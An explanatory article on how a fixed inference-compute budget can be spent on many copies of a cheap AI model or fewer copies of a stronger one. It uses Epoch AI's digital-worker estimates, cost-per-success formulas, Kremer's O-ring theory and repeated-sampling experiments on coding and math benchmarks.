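# More copies of a cheaper AI model or fewer copies of a stronger one

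## What a fixed budget for running AI can buy

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It uses this ability to answer questions, write computer code and plan longer jobs. Training a model and using it are separate expenses. During training, the developer sets the model's internal numbers by running enormous amounts of text through it. The finished model then needs chips every time someone asks it something. Engineers call this stage inference and the computing power it uses inference compute.

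No company has unlimited computing power for running AI, so each has to decide how to use what it has. It can run many copies of a small model, run fewer copies of a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time), or let each copy of any model work longer on its task. The choice affects how much work a stock of chips could do, which matters for forecasts of economic growth and for the worry that human-level AI could overpower people by numbers. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, considers what this could mean for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual job a person can. If each copy needs a lot of computing power, only a few could run, and the world just after the invention would look much as it did before. If each copy needs little, there might be hundreds of millions. A hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American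 worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

### Tokens, copies and what a token costs

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In the basic scheme, it writes one token at a time. It processes the text so far to produce the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand passes through the model.

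The amount of arithmetic in each pass depends on the model's parameters, the internal numbers learned in training. For every token, the chips multiply each parameter in use by some value and add the result to a running total. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation (FLOP), so this takes two FLOPs per parameter. Many recent models split their parameters into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used on a given token are called active parameters, and compute per token grows in proportion to their number.

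Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates the compute needed per token for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so each token takes about 64 billion FLOP before counting attention. Attention is the step that identifies which earlier text is relevant to the next token, and it takes more arithmetic as that text gets longer. A copy working through a long document therefore uses more compute per token than a copy answering a one-line question.

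Even models in the same family can differ a good deal in size. NVIDIA lists 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 13 billion for V4 Flash. At two operations per active parameter, Pro needs 98 billion FLOP per token and Flash needs 26 billion, excluding attention. The same chips could produce nearly four Flash tokens in the time they take to produce one Pro token.

A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own task. A group of chips keeps one set of parameters in memory and uses it to run many copies together, in a batch. Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 for users who each sent 8,000 tokens and got 1,000 back. In the idealized version, total output rose until the batch reached about 870 users. Beyond that, the arithmetic units were fully used, and each extra user only slowed the others down. When each user sent 25,000 tokens, the turning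 point came at about 130 users. Below the turning point, the chips are idle much of the time until data arrives, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch parameters and stored text from memory, also limits how many copies run and how fast.

### Where the budget can go

Developers make small models either by ordinary training on a smaller scale or by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model costs the same to run as any other model of its size and design, but its developer hopes it has learned much of the larger model's skill.

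A buyer pays for a frontier model because it can do things a smaller one gets wrong, or because it needs fewer steps, but the same money buys fewer tokens. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, some of Apple's software engineers can spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At list prices, that buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or about 25 million from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token and a discount on most of the input. This fivefold gap in price need not mean a fivefold gap in compute, because prices include the seller's margin. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost, while OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models.

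Longer work by each copy mostly means more reasoning. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Producing the tokens in those steps takes the same computation as producing any others, whether or not the user reads them. A setting called reasoning effort controls how many tokens the model uses on a task, so the cost per answer can vary even with the same model and chips.

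Reasoning can to some extent make up for a model's smaller size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that a developer who adds reasoning techniques can reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. But whoever runs the model then pays for the extra tokens every time it reasons.

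### Counting workers

Copies of different models doing different amounts of thinking are hard to compare, so estimates of this kind convert everything into human work. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a skilled person does in one hour, whatever time the AI takes. Eight of those make a human-equivalent day. The number of workers that a budget supports is then a division:

**workers = daily compute ÷ (compute per token × tokens per human-equivalent day)**

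The product in the brackets is the compute needed to do one person's daily work. Suppose a model uses 200 billion FLOP per token and needs 2 million tokens to do what a person does in a day. One day's work then takes 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so a company with 10^25 FLOP a day can do the work of 25 million people.

A "worker" in this sense is a quantity of output, not one running copy. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. A copy running at that speed around the clock writes about 3 million tokens a day. That makes it about three workers if a human-equivalent day takes 1 million tokens, and less than half of one if it takes 8 million.

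The formula also assumes that every job succeeds. OpenAI, which sells expensive models, points out in *A scorecard for the AI age* that a cheaper model may need more attempts or more human review where a stronger one finishes in a single pass.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, October 2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla put numbers into this formula using GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest main model. They describe their estimate as speculative, but it is unusually easy to follow because they give nearly every input.

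They first inferred from reporting by The Information that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the industry's standard unit of comparison. Around 44% of these (about 480,000) ran models, and the rest did training and experiments. They estimated that chips running language models reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which left about 10^25 FLOP a day.

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size. Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter, that is 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the daily compute by that range gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

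They then estimated the same quantity from usage. ChatGPT probably sent around 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and outside developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface might add another 25%, for a total of about 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The team saw some support for this estimate in Google's figures, since its models processed a reported 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, which the team put at around 35 trillion a day. This is weaker support than it seems, because the 19 trillion for OpenAI covers only the tokens GPT-5 writes, while Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read, as Epoch AI itself noted the following year about a later Google figure.

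The remaining term is tokens per human-equivalent day, which the team again estimated in two ways. One starts from the speed of human thought, which they put at about 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, and dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But this treats one token of GPT-5's output as worth one token of human thinking. There is no particular reason why the two should be equal, and the ratio varies by task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text in far fewer tokens than a person would "think" while doing it.

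The other estimate uses measurements by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems on software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people take. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

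Combining both routes, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a factor of about 750. Little of this width comes from the number of chips, which the team put at 800,000 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI's whole stock. Tokens per day were uncertain by about a factor of ten. Tokens per human-equivalent day varied by a factor of more than thirty, from 240,000 on the thinking-speed route to 8 million at the top of the METR route. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about electricity demand, identifies this last quantity as the poorly measured one and suggests watching whether future systems stay within the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human workday.

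The result also depends on which tokens one counts. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, reread their instructions and earlier work at each step, and the chips keep that material in memory so that rereading it costs less. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were reread from memory in this way. Charging all of an agent's tokens at the full rate would therefore make the formula give far too few workers.

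The 7 million figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Denain and colleagues said that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because a job contains many tasks and the model failed at some of them however much compute it had. On the tasks it could do, GPT-5 was much cheaper than a person. Debugging that takes a software engineer an hour might cost $50 to $100 in pay, but $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens at $10 per million.

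Epoch AI compared its method with an older one, which divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 workers, which is below even the bottom of Epoch AI's published interval. The article puts the gap between the two results at 500-fold, but the main text's estimate of 7 million workers is only 70 times 100,000. Denain and colleagues' abstract also gives "tens of millions" of workers instead of 7 million. Perhaps both inconsistencies are left over from an earlier draft with a higher median.

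The estimate also covers only one company in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Capacity also depends on more than raw arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity of the chips sold to run agents grew nearly twice as fast as their 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6 times.

### What each choice does to the formula

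None of the three ways of spending touches daily compute. They work on the two terms in the brackets, often in opposite directions.

| Way of spending | Compute per token | Tokens per human-equivalent day |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of a small model | Falls with the number of active parameters | Often rises, as a weaker model takes more steps |
| Fewer copies of a frontier model | Rises | Can fall, if the model works more directly |
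| Longer reasoning by each copy | Nearly constant, creeping up as the text gets longer | Rises with every extra step |

With 10^25 FLOP a day, ignoring the compute used for attention, DeepSeek V4 Pro could write about 100 trillion tokens and V4 Flash about 385 trillion. If each needed 2 million tokens for a day's work, a figure chosen only for illustration, Pro would supply about 50 million workers and Flash about 190 million. But Flash would lose this advantage if it needed 7.5 million tokens to do what Pro does in 2 million, because it took unnecessary steps or had to redo work. Doubling Pro's reasoning effort, so that a day's work took 4 million tokens, would cut its workforce to 25 million. That could still be the better use of the chips if the extra reasoning let Pro complete tasks it would otherwise fail.

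Published totals vary just as much with the choice of model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that one projected stock of chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of copies of the top models, or about 1.9 billion copies of V4 Pro, the cheap option in that comparison. The formula does not account for tasks that the cheaper model cannot do at all. On those tasks, that model's tokens per human-equivalent day are effectively infinite, so the budget buys no workers however many copies are run.

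## Adjusting a count of AI workers for quality

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers comes from a division that counts a day's work as done once the model has written enough tokens for it. A quality-adjusted worker count is the number of AI workers a budget supports after allowing for how often their work succeeds. Calculating it requires the cost of one success, which depends on what an attempt costs, how often attempts succeed and what it costs to check the results.

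### The cost of one success

Suppose each attempt at a task costs c and succeeds with probability p. A checker, which might be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person, then checks each answer at a cost of v. Assume for now that the checker makes no mistakes. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again.

Call the expected total cost E. The first attempt and its check cost c + v. With probability 1 − p the answer is wrong, and the buyer is back at the start with the same expected cost ahead. So E = (c + v) + (1 − p)E, and solving for E gives:

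**cost per success = (c + v) ÷ p**

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed, and the buyer pays for each attempt and its check. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares language models using the same formula without the checking cost.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a strong model costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. If checking is free, as it nearly is when a program runs the tests, a success costs $0.50 on average with the cheap model and $1.67 with the strong one. The strong model costs more per success because it succeeds three times as often but costs ten times as much per attempt.

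If a person has to read every answer, a reviewer who earns $60 an hour and needs two minutes per answer adds $2 to each attempt. A success then costs $2.10 ÷ 0.2 = $10.50 with the cheap model and $3 ÷ 0.6 = $5 with the strong one. The cheap model costs more because the buyer pays for five reviews per success on average, compared with fewer than two for the strong model.

The two models cost the same per success when (0.10 + v) ÷ 0.2 = (1 + v) ÷ 0.6, which gives v = $0.35 and a cost of $2.25 per success. At $60 an hour, $0.35 pays for 21 seconds of the reviewer's time, so the cheaper model is the better buy only if checking an answer takes less than 21 seconds.

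For any two models, the break-even checking cost is:

**v = (p_cheap × c_strong − p_strong × c_cheap) ÷ (p_strong − p_cheap)**

The break-even cost of checking is above zero only if the strong model's price is higher by a larger factor than its success rate. Otherwise the strong model costs less per success even when checking is free. As checks get more expensive, the price of an attempt matters less, and the ratio of the two models' costs per success approaches the ratio of their success rates. In the example, the cheap model's cost per success would approach three times the strong model's.

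### From cost per success to workers

If each task is worth a known number of human-equivalent hours, the count follows directly:

**quality-adjusted workers = (daily budget ÷ cost per success) × hours per task ÷ 8**

Suppose a company spends $1 million a day on tasks that would each take a person one hour. The table shows how many AI workers that buys if the same budget also pays for any checks.

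| What counts | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 1,250,000 | 125,000 |
| Successes, with free checks | 250,000 | 75,000 |
| Successes, with $2 checks | about 11,900 | 25,000 |

Before any adjustment, the cheap model supplies ten times as many workers as the strong one, but with $2 checks it supplies fewer than half as many. About 95% of the money then goes to reviewers, so even a large cut in the cheap model's price would hardly change the result.

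A company may also have plenty of computing power but a limited number of people who can judge the work. The comparison then depends only on each model's success rate, not on the price of an attempt. A thousand reviewers who each check 30 answers an hour can check 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Of these, 48,000 would be right if the cheap model wrote them and 144,000 if the strong model did.

### When the success rate falls to zero

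The 20% success rate assumed for the cheap model would be lower on harder tasks. If the strong model still succeeds 60% of the time, the cheap model costs less per success as long as it succeeds more than 6% of the time with free checks, or more than 42% with $2 checks. With free checks, each success from the cheap model costs $10 at a 1% success rate and $100 at 0.1%. At a success rate of zero, the formula divides by zero, and Erol and colleagues set the cost to infinity.

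If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 20% for the cheap model, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time. Those ten attempts cost as much as one attempt by the strong model, which succeeds 60% of the time. But when p is zero, the chance is still zero for every n, so running more copies doesn't help.

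In practice, a buyer who can't get a right answer from a model hires a person. Erol and colleagues account for this by taking, for each problem, the lower of the model's cost and the estimated cost of an expert. They tested ten models from the second half of 2024 and early 2025, so the winners are long out of date, but the gaps between kinds of task are instructive. Every type of model was good at adding two-digit numbers, and on that task Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B cost about 1/400 as much per correct answer as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high school students, the average cost with an expert available was $15.33 using the Llama model and $2.03 using OpenAI's o3-mini. Most of the $15.33 was presumably the cost of the expert.

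### What an average success rate hides

The formula uses a single p, but two models with the same average success rate can gain very different amounts from repeated attempts. Suppose one model has a 20% chance on every task, while another always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 20% on a test that allows one attempt per task. With ten attempts per task, the first solves 89% of the tasks, while the second still solves 20% because retrying never changes its result.

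The formula's cost estimate is also wrong in less extreme cases. Suppose a model succeeds 39% of the time on one task and 1% of the time on another. Its average is 20%, so at $0.10 per attempt with free checks, the formula gives a cost of $0.50 per success. The actual expected costs are about $0.26 for the easier task and $10 for the harder one, or $5.13 on average. Dividing by an average success rate always underestimates the cost of finishing tasks of mixed difficulty, because a few hard tasks use up most of the attempts.

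Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, criticize the cost-of-pass because a model with accuracy a can't be relied on to answer a given question correctly after 1/a tries. The tries are independent only if each one is on a freshly drawn question. Their criticism is right for average accuracy, but Erol and colleagues define the success rate separately for each problem and estimate it by repeatedly running the model on that problem. Erol and colleagues' cost estimates are therefore more reliable than a figure calculated from a published benchmark score. Their method takes many runs per problem, though, and a success rate of 1% is hard to tell from zero.

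The same problem arises with copies of different models. Zellinger and Liu (2025) note in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* that small and large models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. A strong model that succeeds on 60% of all tasks will therefore usually succeed on less than 60% of the tasks a cheap model has already failed.

### When a wrong answer does harm

Now suppose the checker, which so far has caught every mistake, passes all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. For every 100 attempts by the cheap model, it passes 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so one accepted answer in six is wrong. For every 100 attempts by the strong model, it passes 60 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so one in 31 is wrong. The cheap model's accepted answers are less reliable even though both models went through the same check.

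A wrong answer can cost much more than the attempt that produced it. Zellinger and Thomson set a price on each error, the amount a buyer would pay to avoid it, and add it to the cost of running the model. They don't allow retries, so the model answers each task only once. In the example, each task then costs $0.10 + 0.8D with the cheap model and $1 + 0.4D with the strong one, where D is the price of an error. The strong model is the better choice when D is above $2.25.

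Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The three reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the other three but made far fewer mistakes. If waiting costs nothing, the reasoning models were the better value once a mistake cost more than one cent, according to the paper's summary, or 20 cents, according to its results section. If a person needs five minutes to redo a question, a mistake costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour. When waiting costs up to $5 a minute, the threshold rises to about $10. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, since they came from the public training portion of MATH.

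The damage from a mistake is hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson use medical diagnosis as an example. They assume that a malpractice suit costs $500,000, that a doctor faces one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two thirds of suits involve a real error and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The expected cost of an error is then about $333. This figure includes only what the doctor pays in lawsuits, not any harm to patients who never sue. They conclude from their results that people automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available. This is sound advice for work that nobody checks, but it is too strong for work where a test suite catches the mistakes, because a failed attempt there costs little more than the tokens.

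### Why quantity can be a poor substitute for quality

Economists studied the trade-off between more workers and better workers long before language models existed. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) tries to explain why a few people in some professions earn much more than others who are nearly as good. Part of the explanation is that lesser talent is often a poor substitute for greater talent. Listening to several mediocre singers doesn't add up to one outstanding performance, and patients will pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who is 10% more successful at saving lives.

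The rest of Rosen's explanation is that a singer puts the same effort into a recording whether a thousand people buy it or a million, so the best performers can take over most of a market. This is only partly true of AI models. A company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, but the best model can't serve everyone if there isn't enough inference compute, which leaves room for cheaper models.

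Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, looked at work made up of many tasks. He named the theory after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the shuttle had thousands of other components. In his model, a worker's skill q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. For example, a worker with a skill of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. If there are n tasks with one worker on each, and we ignore machinery, expected output is:

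**output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ**

B is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Because the formula multiplies the workers' skills together, small differences in skill become large differences in output. With 50 tasks, workers with a skill of 0.99 keep about 61% of the product's value on average, while workers with a skill of 0.95 keep about 8%.

Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace one good worker with several worse ones on the same task, just as a team can't replace a good quarterback with two mediocre ones. Halving the skill of everyone in two of the tasks would cut output by 75%, however good the other workers are. An AI workforce that is excellent at most parts of a job and poor at two would have a similar bottleneck problem. Kremer also shows that firms with better workers choose products with more steps, because their workers are less likely to make a mistake that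 ruins the product. By the same reasoning, a stronger model would let a company take on longer projects and do its existing ones more reliably.

Kremer's evidence is indirect. He lists ten patterns that his theory would explain, such as large wage gaps between rich and poor countries and higher pay for secretaries at major law firms than at local ones. He acknowledges that each could have other causes.

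### Work that adds up

The opposite assumption is that a better worker is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Economists call this measuring labor in efficiency units. It suits work that produces many separate items. Kremer himself cites a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills in which one worker in New England did as much as 2.3 in Germany or nearly 6 in Japan. A mill owner could make up for lower productivity by hiring more workers.

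Epoch AI's formula for counting digital workers depends on this assumption, and Epoch AI states it openly in an analysis of why an AI economy might grow faster and faster. There, twice as much inference compute runs twice as many copies and produces twice the output. Better training raises the output from each unit of inference compute. A developer can also trade the two, using ten times less compute for training and making up for it with about ten times more for inference, though the exact rate is uncertain. Output is then proportional to:

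**I × T^c**

where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is around 1. If c is exactly 1, doubling both gives four times the output. On this view, one can always make up for a weaker model by running more of it. Epoch AI cautions that the trade works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A model too weak to do the task at all is outside that span.

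Whether a job behaves like Kremer's or like the cotton mill depends heavily on where the checks are. When a job has several steps that must all be right, and the only check comes at the end and doesn't show which step went wrong, the model must start over after every failure. If there is a check after each step, the model repeats only the step that failed. The table gives the cost per finished job in both cases for the cheap and strong models from before, with free checks.

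| Steps | Cheap, check at end | Strong, check at end | Cheap, check every step | Strong, check every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $1.67 | $0.50 | $1.67 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $5.56 | $1.00 | $3.33 |
| 3 | $37.50 | $13.89 | $1.50 | $5.00 |
| 5 | about $1,560 | about $64 | $2.50 | $8.33 |

With a check at every step, the cheap model costs less than a third as much as the strong one for a job of any length, and the workers can be added up as efficiency units. With a single check at the end, the cheap model's cost advantage nearly disappears in a two-step job, and in a five-step job the cheap model costs about 24 times as much as the strong one.

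Kremer considers a version of his theory in which workers spot mistakes between stages and stop working on anything defective. A mistake still destroys all the earlier work on the product, so the most skilled workers do the last stages. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. Much AI work avoids this problem because anyone can save a copy of a program or document before the next step and return to it after a failure. A saved copy can't undo steps with effects outside the computer, such as sending an email or running a chemistry experiment.

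Assigning several workers to one task also brings the two theories closer together. Kremer gives the example of two pilots, one of whom is there in case the other fails, and suggests that letting firms choose the number of workers per task might connect his approach with efficiency units. By the earlier formula, four independent attempts by the cheap model, which together cost $0.40, succeed at least once 59% of the time, almost as often as one $1 attempt by the strong model. But the buyer needs a way to tell which attempt is right.

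### Counting AI workers by number and skill

Some recent economic models include both the number of AI workers and how much each knows. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) assign every problem a difficulty between 0 and 1, and every person or AI agent a level of knowledge on the same scale. An agent solves a problem only if its knowledge is greater than the problem's difficulty. The available compute sets the number of AI agents, all of which have the same knowledge.

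This is the all-or-nothing case from earlier, where trying again never helps. With difficulties spread evenly, 1,000 agents with a knowledge of 0.425 solve 425 problems out of 1,000, and 500 agents with a knowledge of 0.85 solve 425 out of 500. The two groups are equal in efficiency units, but all the problems the first group solves are easier than 0.425, while half of those the second group solves are harder than that. Adding agents to the first group would solve more easy problems but no hard ones. Nick Bostrom draws the same distinction between collective superintelligence, which comes from having many minds, and quality superintelligence, which comes from having better ones.

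Agents who get stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable for help, which takes a fixed amount of the helper's time whether or not the helper knows the answer. If each question takes half the time needed to work on a problem, one person can support about 3.5 agents with a knowledge of 0.425, or about 13 with a knowledge of 0.85, because the better agents ask less often. In this model, firms never assign AI agents to help other AI agents, since they all get stuck on the same problems. Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is plentiful compared with human time, so there are more agents than experts can help. The remaining agents work alone and leave the harder problems unsolved.

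Ide and Talamàs also explain why firms choosing among AI models that need similar amounts of compute would run only the most capable one. Human workers each bring their own time, but AI models compete for the same chips. Firms would use a weaker model only if it needed much less compute. The cheap model in the example might qualify, since it solves 2 new problems per dollar while the strong one solves 0.6. This relies on a steady supply of new problems, which Ide and Talamàs assume. With a fixed list of 1,000 problems, a cheap model that can solve only a fifth of them would stop at 200, however many copies a company ran.

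*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* simplifies by ranking every person and every AI on a single scale of knowledge, so anyone higher up can solve everything that those below can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead gives each agent two kinds of knowledge. An AI can then know more than a person about one subject and less about another, so neither can be ranked as more skilled overall. The same model could describe two AI systems with different strengths. A buyer choosing between them would need a separate success rate for each kind of work, and the same budget would support a different number of workers for each kind.

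## Many attempts by a smaller model

The cost-per-success formula assumes that a buyer can keep asking until an answer passes the check. Engineers call it repeated sampling when a model attempts the same task many times and the buyer keeps one answer. The usual argument for spending a fixed budget this way on a small model is that ten of its attempts may cost no more than one by a frontier model.

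### Draw, check, keep

For each new token, a language model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In repeated sampling, the software starts N copies of the model on the same question, and unlike the agents in a team, none of them sees what the others write. The chips need to process the question only once before generating the N answers. A checker then examines the answers. The software keeps one that passes, or the one with the highest score, and discards the rest.

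The method can fail because no attempt is right, or because the checker doesn't pick the right one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the word coverage for the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the final result as a product:

**success rate = coverage × share of covered tasks on which the checker keeps a right answer**

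With 90% coverage and a checker that finds the right answer half the time, the buyer ends up with 45%.

As before, the probability of at least one right answer in N independent attempts at a single task is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows how many attempts it takes to reach 90%.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Attempts needed for a 90% chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 5% | 45 |
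| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |

In the earlier example, ten attempts cost as much as one by the strong model. Ten attempts are nearly enough in the first row and far too few in the last two.

### Why coverage grows slowly

Brown and colleagues had Google's Gemma-2B attempt competitive programming problems from the CodeContests set. (The number before the B gives a model's parameters in billions.) A single attempt solved 0.02% of the problems on average, and 10,000 attempts at each problem solved 7.1% of them. If every problem had had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%.

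The formula goes wrong here because 0.02% is an average over problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of tasks, averaging 50%. If every task had a 50% chance, ten attempts would leave about one task in a thousand unsolved. With the even spread, they leave one in eleven, since the share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, so later attempts go almost entirely to tasks the model is unlikely to solve.

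Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what kind of spread produces the curves that Brown and colleagues had measured. On any single problem, the chance of still having no right answer shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. They confirmed this with Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 problems from the MATH competition set. Averaged over all the problems, though, coverage follows a much slower curve, called a power law:

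**coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))**

Once coverage is high, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is roughly a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Halving that share takes four times as many attempts if b is 1/2 and 16 times as many if b is 1/4. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this curve appears when the density of tasks with a success rate near p behaves like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero and, under mild assumptions, only then. The set therefore has to contain many tasks that the model can almost never do, and b depends on how their density changes near p = 0.

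This lets a buyer forecast the results of more attempts without running them all. The buyer can estimate each task's success rate from a modest number of attempts, fit a distribution to those rates and simulate the rest. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less compute than fitting the curve directly, for the same accuracy. The forecast still relies on a guess about success rates too low to measure. Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. Those failures don't show whether the true success rate is one in a million or zero.

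### What copies of one model share

Attempts by one model also tend to go wrong in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They split the error of each answer into a part common to all of a model's attempts at that question and a part that varied between attempts. The common part made up a median of 90.6% of the variance.

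A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent attempts. If ρ is the share of the variance that is common, N attempts are worth

**N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

independent ones. With ρ at 0.906, thirty attempts are worth 1.1, and no number of attempts is worth more than 1/0.906, which is also about 1.1. Averaging thirty answers cut the error of a single one by a median of 1.7%. It would have cut the error by 74% to 79% if each model's answers had been scattered around the truth on every question.

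This doesn't contradict the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. When Fortuna and Bertalanič held the question fixed, the remaining errors of two attempts were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. The copies work independently, but they share a model, so they have trouble with the same questions and err in the same direction on them. The study covers mostly small models with their reasoning modes switched off, and it averages answers instead of checking them. Averaging is realistic for estimates, because there is usually nothing to check them against.

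*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a theorem on the same problem for groups of different models. If every pair of models has equally correlated errors, under one common statistical model of correlation, the error rate stays above a fixed floor however many models are added, even when their answers are combined in the best possible way. More variety can help when more copies do not. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system for solving abstract grid puzzles in which extra samples at the last stage seemed to bring diminishing returns, while a wider range of early candidates was a better use of compute.

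### The experiments of 2024

Three papers from 2024 argued for small models under a fixed budget. In *The Larger the Better?*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) compared versions of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. One answer from the 70B model took as much arithmetic as about ten answers from the 7B model. On the same eight chips, it took as much time as 14. Hassid and colleagues gave each model as many attempts as fitted into the budget and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed all its unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on known cases.

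On two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, the 7B and 13B models beat the 34B and 70B models at every budget, by 5% to 15% when budgets were small. They reached a score of 60% on HumanEval in a quarter of the time the larger models needed. Results were more mixed on APPS, a set of 5,000 harder problems. The 13B model was still the best at almost every budget, and on the hardest problems it beat the 70B model by about 5% for the same running time, but the 7B model kept up only when budgets were small. Hassid and colleagues suggest that a task of a given difficulty may need a model of some minimum size.

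In these experiments, the same tests picked the answer and graded it, so the checker was perfect by construction. The same is true of Brown and colleagues' main results. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem from Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B and compared coverage for equal amounts of arithmetic. The 8B model was always ahead on MATH, on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, and on formal proofs that a program can verify. The 70B model was almost always ahead on CodeContests.

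When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, models of the same family traced nearly the same curve, shifted sideways. So the weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of the stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage. This suggests why the better choice changes with the task. The 70B model costs about nine times as much per token as the 8B model. If the 8B model needs five times as many attempts, it reaches higher coverage at every budget, but if it needs twenty times as many, the 70B model does.

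Their best-known result concerns SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues reported by users of open-source software. Each model used the same agent program. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of issues solved.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
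| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

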